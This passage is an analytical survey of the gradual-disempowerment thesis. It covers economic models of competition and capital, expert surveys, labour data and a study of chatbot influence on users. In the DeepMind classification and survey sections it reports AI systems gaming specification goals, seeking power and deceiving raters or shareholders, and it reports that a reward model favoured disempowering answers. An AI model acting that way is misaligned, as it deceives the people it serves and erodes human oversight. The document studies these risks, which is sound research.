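Shulman's argument also depends on being able to postpone happiness. The Eudaimonians' beneficiaries do not exist yet, so their happiness can wait ten billion years. People who are already alive need food and shelter throughout the race, and a company or country that supports them has to pay for this while it competes. When Christiano cited Shulman's post in the 2021 discussion of the Production Web, he therefore added that he thought keeping people safe and as comfortable as they are now would take very little from a fast-growing economy.

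### Selection for patience

Christiano had been optimistic about competition for years. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argued that evolution does not favour selfishness once agents can plan far ahead. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both will gather resources first, because an altruist who started by making people happy would lose the territory to the other. Selection would therefore do little to favour either agent.

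He thought history looks different for two reasons. Animals mostly follow short-range drives and do not work backwards from a distant goal, so only those with a drive to multiply end up multiplying. People, meanwhile, cannot reliably copy their values into the next generation. A charitable foundation meant to last for centuries has to hire new staff, whose values gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. Machine intelligences might escape both limits if their makers could choose the values of each new generation directly.

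Selection would then reward patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about politics a hundred years from now use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today. Christiano expected people's long-term wishes to be fairly altruistic, partly because people tend to be high-minded about the distant future. He guessed that a bargain among everyone's long-term interests might be ten times worse than what his own values would recommend, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thought altruists might create most of the world's value with only 1 percent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to bring large, happy populations into existence.

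However, this process would benefit a patient fanatic as much as a patient altruist. A commenter also objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other kinds of mind, at least in the versions people could build in time. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and he put the chance that people would handle this between 50 and 90 percent. In the long run, he thought, a rival that could not reason about the future would win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

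The essay hints at his later pessimism. Christiano observed that organizations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that value it as a means to something else, and he hoped this was temporary. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes roughly what happens if it is permanent, and a later reviewer called it a "dark mirror" of the 2013 essay.

### How fast a spender falls behind

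In the 2021 discussion, Christiano estimated the size of the disadvantage. He said that if the average owner saves 99 percent of their income and he saves only 95 percent, his share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The calculation is easy to check. Suppose all income comes from wealth, everyone earns the same return, and everyone reinvests what they save. An owner who saves a fraction s then grows richer at a rate proportional to s, while total wealth grows at a rate proportional to the average saving rate, S. When total wealth has grown by a factor G, the owner's wealth has grown by G^(s/S), and the owner's share of the total has changed by a factor of

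G^(s/S − 1).

With Christiano's figures this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69. His share falls by a little less than a third, which supports his point better than his own figure of half. To lose half, he would have to save only about 91.5 percent, or keep saving 95 percent until the economy had grown 28 million-fold.

The same formula covers owners who earn lower returns, since it depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with everyone else's. The table assumes an average saving rate of 99 percent and 10,000-fold growth.

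| Owner | Share of all wealth, compared with the start | Own wealth, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saves 95%, earns the average return | 69% | About 6,900 times |
| Saves 50%, earns the average return | 1% | About 105 times |
| Saves 99%, earns nine-tenths of the average return | 40% | About 4,000 times |
| Saves 99%, earns half the average return | 1% | 100 times |

Modest spending is therefore cheap, unlike heavy spending. Bostrom's hobbyists lose nearly their whole share by spending a tenth of their return, but only because the economy around them grows about 10²¹-fold in a thousand years. The loss depends on how much growth remains, so if growth eventually reaches physical limits, as colonization does in Shulman's argument, their share stops shrinking.

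The model leaves out taxes, war and expropriation. Taxes usually help those who save less, and Christiano pointed out that governments already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than low savers would lose to this kind of competition. Low-tax countries might gradually win out, but he expected that to happen even more slowly. War and expropriation work in the other direction and can take everything at once. Christiano thought the most obvious ways for competition to do harm were a race into space with insecure property rights and war between blocs that save at different rates. The model also ignores scarce land and energy, and it does not cover people who start with no wealth.

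### Small advantages, early on

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. But he worried about the period when several groups are racing to automate and those that care only about power might quickly outgrow the rest. He argued that their advantages would add up, even if each was too small to get regulators or heads of state to negotiate. He expected coordination to take the most effort. Christiano thought that, unless alignment turned out to be hard, the pressure Critch described was too weak to matter on any relevant timescale.

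Christiano and Critch were partly describing different disadvantages. Christiano's example concerns what an owner spends, while Critch's companies lose ground because they are slow. A firm that stops to consult people may consume no more than its rivals and still earn a lower return, like the owners in the last two rows of the table. If consulting people reduces its growth rate by a tenth, it keeps 40 percent of its original share. If the reduction is half, it keeps 1 percent. Neither estimated which reduction is closer to the truth.

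Product markets can also be harsher than the formula implies. An investor who earns half the average return still gets richer every year, but a company that takes twice as long as its rivals to deliver may lose all its customers. Its owners can protect their wealth by selling their shares and investing in a faster company, but this puts more money into businesses that operate without consulting people, whose spread Critch feared.

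### When a smaller share means going without

Every owner in the table becomes at least 100 times richer. In Bostrom's terms, they are outcompeted relatively but not absolutely, and under the 2025 thesis they are relatively disempowered. Whether they are in danger depends on what their money can buy.

A smaller share of anything in fixed supply is a smaller amount of it. Suppose landowners always receive 5 percent of the world's income. If income grows 10,000-fold and the amount of land stays the same, the rent on each acre also rises 10,000-fold. A tenant who is 105 times richer can then afford about 1 percent of the land they used to rent. If landowners' share of income rises to 50 percent because machines use land too, the tenant can afford about a tenth of a percent. Better farming might make up for some of this, and people who own their land do not have to rent it. But someone can grow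 steadily richer by most measures and still become unable to afford the land they live on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which competition has squeezed out human interests. Food and other goods that take a lot of resources to produce are hard to get, while anything AI can make mainly by thinking is nearly free, including entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters. AI-designed drugs that keep people in pleasant moods might also be plentiful. The paper compares people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which are housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

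### Cowen's checks and balances

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the gradual disempowerment thesis in a February 2025 blog post, *Gradual Empowerment?*. He called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was very far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control, and he saw no reason for people to lose power altogether. Others were already copying the Chinese AI model DeepSeek cheaply, so he expected AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners who keep one another in check.

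Cowen's main argument is that people do not collude well enough to strip a lone individual of everything. One person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen thought AI systems would not collude well enough either, since those in China and those in America are unlikely to work together much. He wrote that the paper would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had seriously modelled the chance of worldwide collusion among AI systems. He thought "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

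This argument works well against a story in which AI systems collude against people, but the 2025 thesis does not depend on collusion. In it, companies replace workers because their competitors do, without any agreement among them. Competition among AI systems may even speed up the process. Cowen's example of the lone individual also comes from a world in which states still need their people, and according to the thesis, that need is likely to disappear.

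His point about ownership is harder to dismiss, because people who own the machines do not depend on demand for their labour. But an owner needs more than a cheap copy of a model. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. It argues that AI that replaces labour makes capital more important and entrenches whoever already has power.

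### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider who would end up owning things. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Hammers are worth less when there are too few workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can do all the work, adding capital no longer requires more workers, and that share rises towards 100 percent.

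Income would then be about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which is of little use to a robot economy. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone from then on had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and avoided sudden losses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

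Trammell and Patel do not expect all investors to earn equal returns. In the United States, the fraction of corporate capital in private firms, which small investors can rarely buy into, has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The future would belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and bind their heirs to do the same. This is very close to Christiano's selection for patience, except that patience helps only those who already have capital. They also expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts that spend slowly, which slightly supports Christiano's hope for altruists.

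Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with labour they already have. Oil or minerals would not make up for this loss, because owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income.

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital, which they call essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Such a tax would be hard to enforce, since robot factories need no local workforce and can go anywhere. Faster growth would make enforcement harder by letting capital shift between countries sooner. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade, but at 100 percent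 this would take no more than a year. A successful tax haven's economy might soon be larger than those of the countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complained that he kept losing track of the different parts of this argument, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. He singled out the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is then the only real remedy. A reader can accept the forecast about labour and reject the remedy. Trammell and Patel themselves mention alternatives, including rules forcing the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, though they concede that such rules would work much like a tax on saving.

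### Sharing the proceeds

Other economists also expect that people without capital would do badly if governments did nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals with a baseline of no intervention in three situations, where AI is only a tool, fully automates some essential tasks, or fully automates all of them. Without intervention, inequality rises because everyone has one brain but a few people can own most of the machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a result by Korinek and Lockwood that wages can fall steeply when machines become near-perfect substitutes for human thought, unless people share in income from other sources. It also describes universal basic capital, a proposal to give every citizen a stake in the machines instead of a monthly payment.

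Choosing when to introduce such policies is difficult. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* also reports Thümmel's finding that governments should subsidize robots at first and tax them only later, when they are cheap and inequality has widened. But *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which builds on the 2025 thesis, argues that governments should pass a tax on AI use in advance, while they still have a reason to look after workers. Waiting may be better economically but make the tax harder to pass. To support its warning that governments could lose their reason to look after workers, the 2026 paper claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for both countries.

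Legal scholars have offered a simpler answer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for a kind of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that it would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that governments could tax these corporations and pay the people whose jobs they take, and that such a tax might discourage work less than a tax on humans does, since humans can choose leisure instead. For other kinds of disempowerment, it relies on people still being able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that this assumes votes will still count, which is the point in dispute.

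Trammell and Patel take that worry seriously but think democracy could survive. As long as it does, redistribution should become easier, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard. Power may also come from the ability to destroy things, not only from being needed to produce them. If ordinary people kept enough of that ability to demand a say, they could stay influential without jobs, much as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym. But a threat strong enough to restrain a government with a robot army might also be strong enough to kill a great many people, and Trammell and Patel admit that such an army would make revolts easier to suppress.

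Kulveit thinks economists are too conservative about AGI. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he accuses them of changing the numbers in their models while assuming that the structure of society stays much the same. An economist who commented on the post largely agreed, and added that small changes to familiar models are far easier to publish in journals than work on transformative AI.

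These models depend most on property rights, which someone would still have to enforce. One reader of the LessWrong post *On owning galaxies* granted that it is not obvious that anything like property will survive, but defended its survival as one scenario among many. The reader wrote that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI will more probably follow the rules its developer wrote than redistribute all wealth for the good of humanity.

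Human ownership could also shrink legally. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and stock markets rise and fall with industries in which robots serve robots. The only humans who still matter economically are the tiny fraction who own robots, in places that still allow people to own machines more intelligent than themselves. Other humans can still vote, but robots make up most of the electorate.

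## How specialists rate slow failure and what can be measured so far

Critch gave only his own odds of a slow extinction. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which appeared in June 2021, covered a wider group of specialists. The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

Respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had occurred. Their answers measure how likely the scenarios were relative to one another, but not how worried respondents were overall. For example, a researcher who saw a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and gave one scenario a tenth of that would be giving the scenario a 1 percent chance overall.

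### The 2021 survey

Two of the five scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first, based on Part I, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". In the second, based on Part II, developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence. The other three were a single hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over the world, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse of AI.

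The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 percent. As a group, the respondents thought Part I about as likely as the hostile superintelligence scenario, which had received far more scrutiny. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their estimate for the older superintelligence scenario since they entered the field.

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the options. Answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario. That figure would have been about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence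 in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

The wording probably lowered the score for Part I, because it excluded any case in which the hostile superintelligence or Part II also occurred. Christiano thought the slow loss of control makes the sudden breakdown possible, so a respondent who agreed with him would have put much of the probability of slow failure under Part II.

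In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors acknowledged that overlap between the scenarios was a problem and called the results "signposts". A reader complained that one question seemed to combine the danger of using AI too much with that of using it too little. The author confirmed this, defended the choice, and agreed that the instructions should have made it clear.

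Critch's Production Web and the 2025 thesis came after the survey, so respondents with a similar scenario in mind would probably have chosen "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they meant by that option, most of which had never been made public.

A later, larger survey by the research group AI Impacts is less helpful on this question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is reasonable, but an estimate that covers every cause can't distinguish slow failure from fast failure. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group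 of specialists about gradual disempowerment as a separate scenario.

### How DeepMind's researchers classed the stories

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team sorted the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause and by route to disaster. One cause is *specification gaming*, in which bad feedback rewards behavior that a competent and well-motivated AI would not have chosen. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system meets situations unlike its training and competently pursues a goal nobody intended. In the first route to disaster, an AI system seeks power because its goals are wrong. In the second, many systems interact in complicated ways while people depend on them too heavily to stop them.

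The team classified both Part I of Christiano's story and Critch's account as specification gaming that leads to disaster through interacting systems. This fits Part I, in which a police AI learns to reduce complaints because its training rewards that. It fits Critch's account less well, because he thought his stories could come true even if each system served its owner fairly well, while the classification attributes them to a fault in training. The team was looking for technical causes and set aside catastrophes that come mainly from poor human decisions, so it had no separate category for company boards failing to agree on a slowdown. It also said it had done little analysis of interactions among many systems.

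The team shared the view that if misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, the most likely route is power-seeking by a misaligned system. A commenter found this surprising, arguing that training on human ratings already rewards AI systems for deceiving their raters, so a story like Part I needs fewer assumptions than one about a system that plans to deceive people in order to gain power. When another reader asked how deception alone could be fatal, the commenter answered that companies will let AI run much of the economy because it is profitable, and that systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to earn more, whether or not they intend to.

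One of the team's researchers, speaking only for himself, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone prevent it. He put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception, which would mean that less than 5 percent of the risk from misalignment comes from systems that never realize that deceiving people serves their purpose. But the two of them had trouble agreeing on what "explicit" meant, since a system could pick up habits that mislead people without ever reasoning about it, much as people deceive others by first deceiving themselves. Explicit deception can also be gradual, since the automated advisers in Part I might deliberately deceive shareholders for years.

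Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind listed structural risks as one of four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence, along with misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, was among the contributors. Their paper focused on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment, but that choice of what to work on is poor evidence that the contributors thought structural risks less likely.

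### What would count as evidence

Expert opinion can't show whether people are losing influence now. Kulveit's group proposed measures for each system it wrote about, but warned that researchers have no outside reference point for many of these systems. The table lists some of the measures beside familiar figures that could look good even as people lost influence.

| System | Measures proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Figures that could look good anyway |
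| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; the amount AI systems spend without supervision | Economic growth and technological progress |
| Culture | How much widely read or watched material people create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies | The quantity and quality of art and entertainment |
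| States | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic procedures still change outcomes | Crime, low-level corruption, tax revenue and public services |

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason a well-run state could be a warning sign. Automated police that can predict crime can also predict protests, and they could stop any challenge to the government before it began. The crime rate could be low whether or not they did this.

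"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Suppose a company pays out 60 of every 100 dollars it earns as wages, then replaces half its staff with rented AI that costs 10 dollars. Wages fall to 30 dollars, and most of the difference goes to the company's owners and the AI supplier. Standard accounts would record a smaller share for labour and a larger one for capital, whether the owners direct the AI closely or have no idea what it is doing.

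Some of the proposed measures can mislead. Laws were getting longer and more complicated well before AI could draft them, so that trend alone isn't evidence of AI influence. If a government required a person to approve every major company decision, the recorded share of decisions made by AI would fall, even if that person approved everything without reading it. Christiano's problem of measurable goals therefore also affects the measures meant to detect it.

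Kulveit's group also wants to track how power moves between systems, for example by measuring AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. Nobody appears to have combined such measures into an index of human influence. Anyone who tried would have to decide how to weigh, for example, a stronger vote against a smaller share of the economy.

### Is the thesis hard to refute?

No figure for growth or income could refute the gradual disempowerment thesis by itself, because the thesis is compatible with both rising prosperity (relative disempowerment) and falling prosperity (absolute disempowerment). This is a weakness in an argument for governments giving up some of AI's benefits.

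But the thesis also predicts that institutions will serve people less well as they need people less, and this prediction could turn out to be false. If several countries automated most of their work, armies and civil services, and for decades afterwards their governments still changed course when voters asked them to, that would be strong evidence against it. Comparing industries or regions that automate at different speeds could provide earlier evidence on a smaller scale.

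The thesis is testable in principle, but for now it is hard to refute because defenders could always answer that the decline has not started yet. To rule this out, they would have to say in advance how much loss of influence a given level of automation should produce. The 2025 paper doesn't do this, and it lists the thresholds among its open research questions. The most convincing test would also come very late, and if the thesis is right, people who waited for the result might no longer be able to act on it.

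### Jobs and wages

Most of the available data concern employment. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think that the main change is reduced hiring, and that layoffs matter less.

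The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million jobs expected from the earlier trend, so its size depends on that trend. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the trend, but it is measured from a high point, because companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers warned that the end of that hiring boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

Their figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. Higher interest rates should have affected other industries too, although they may have hit some heavy users of AI, such as software, especially hard.

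RAISE US has a stake in the issue. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. One of its founders, the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, fears unemployment that could "destabilize our country and our democracy". She sees people without work as a threat to the state, whereas the 2025 thesis from Kulveit's group predicts that the state will eventually be able to ignore them.

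*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds the damage at the start of careers. It compares new college graduates by how exposed their field of study is to AI. For those in the most exposed fields, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

Another study, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), used records of what people do with Claude to sort 321 occupations by how much they use AI, then compared changes in wages and employment in high-use and low-use occupations between 2015 and 2025. This design removes permanent differences between occupations and any shock that affects all of them equally. Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth in high-use occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment.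 They concluded that companies are keeping the gains from AI by paying people less, not by employing fewer of them.

The steepest decline, 24.3 percent, was among service workers, and top earners showed no significant change. This is odd if AI is the cause, because highly paid office workers use it heavily. Wages for low-paid service work had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and the slowdown may partly be the end of that rise. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo. Claude is only one of the AI systems people use at work.

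These results can be consistent with each other. A fall in the hiring of beginners could leave total employment in an occupation nearly unchanged for several years, and the wage study's data stop in 2025. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* reports that standard data may not fully capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, so official statistics may also miss some of the new work that AI creates.

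So far the effects are small compared with what the thesis predicts. Edlich and Slok estimate that workers are losing at least $28 billion a year, about a tenth of one percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy. If all of it went to company owners, labour's share of income (about 60 percent, the long-run figure in the 2025 paper) would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Beginners' difficulty finding work may matter more in the long run, because people who never get a first job don't gain the experience to supervise machines later.

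Even large job losses would be evidence only for the first link in the argument, falling dependence on human labour. Researchers would still have to show that people lose influence as a result. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, connected jobs to bargaining power in an essay that Irwin and Brown quote. He wants governments to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments, because workers with several offers can demand better conditions. Teachers and carers can also strike, unlike people who live on state payments.

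### What people hand over to chatbots

The 2025 paper also called for closer monitoring of how AI systems influence their users. Sharma and colleagues did something similar in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

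When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, since a moderate case that the model rated severe would pass.

Some users let the AI decide a great deal for them. In one group of conversations, people asked for romantic messages word for word, were told when to send them, and immediately returned for the next one, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. In a milder pattern, users treated Claude as a judge of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person".

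The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on society and culture showed moderate or severe potential for distortion. For software development, which made up around 40 percent of use, the rate was below 1 percent. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, at 0.076 percent of all conversations, but that would be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily.

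The researchers found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

The rise in such conversations over 2025 was clearest after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to those models. They also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. Although it was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

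The study doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the loss affects a person's ability to see the world accurately or live by their values. By this definition, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. This is an important omission for the 2025 thesis because, in the stories of slow failure, people who can't run a system themselves can't take it back. The study also covers only people chatting with one company's assistant. When two automated companies negotiate with each other, there is no user whose judgment a researcher could examine.

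### Noticing a trend and stopping it

The 2025 paper warns that gradual disempowerment may cause harms that "we cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance", and Christiano thought people might never agree on a moment when things went wrong. Yet Boak mentions critics who already warn of doomsday scenarios, and Irwin and Brown write that policymakers are grappling with the possibility that AI will permanently and severely reduce demand for workers.

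This worry counts against any version of the story in which nobody sees a problem coming. It doesn't show that people have noticed a loss of influence, because someone can worry about losing a job without thinking about who controls the economy. Christiano expected much of the public to have a vague sense of trouble, so the worry fits his account quite well. Better evidence against him would be wide agreement on which decisions people had lost control of and how to regain it.

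People can also worry about AI in general while approving of it in their own lives, as the high ratings that users gave to distorting conversations in the Claude study suggest. A person could fear AI's effect on the job market and still be grateful to a chatbot for writing a difficult letter to their sister.

Even people who see the trend may be unable to do much about it alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that once AI carries a large part of culture and conversation, people who avoid it will have less contact with others, and that some parts of culture may become impossible to reach without an AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with courts. Laws could do more than personal choices, but the more a limit on AI reduces companies' profits, the more they gain by getting around it.

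A worried public could still succeed. Voters have forced governments to regulate profitable industries before, and in 2026 governments still depend on people's taxes and work, which by the thesis's reasoning should make this a relatively good time to act. Opinion polls could help test that reasoning. Political scientists have long compared what majorities want with the laws that follow, and they could do the same for AI. A gap alone would prove little, since governments ignored majorities long before AI. But if it grew fastest in the countries whose governments had come to depend least on their citizens' work, Kulveit's group would have the kind of evidence it now lacks.
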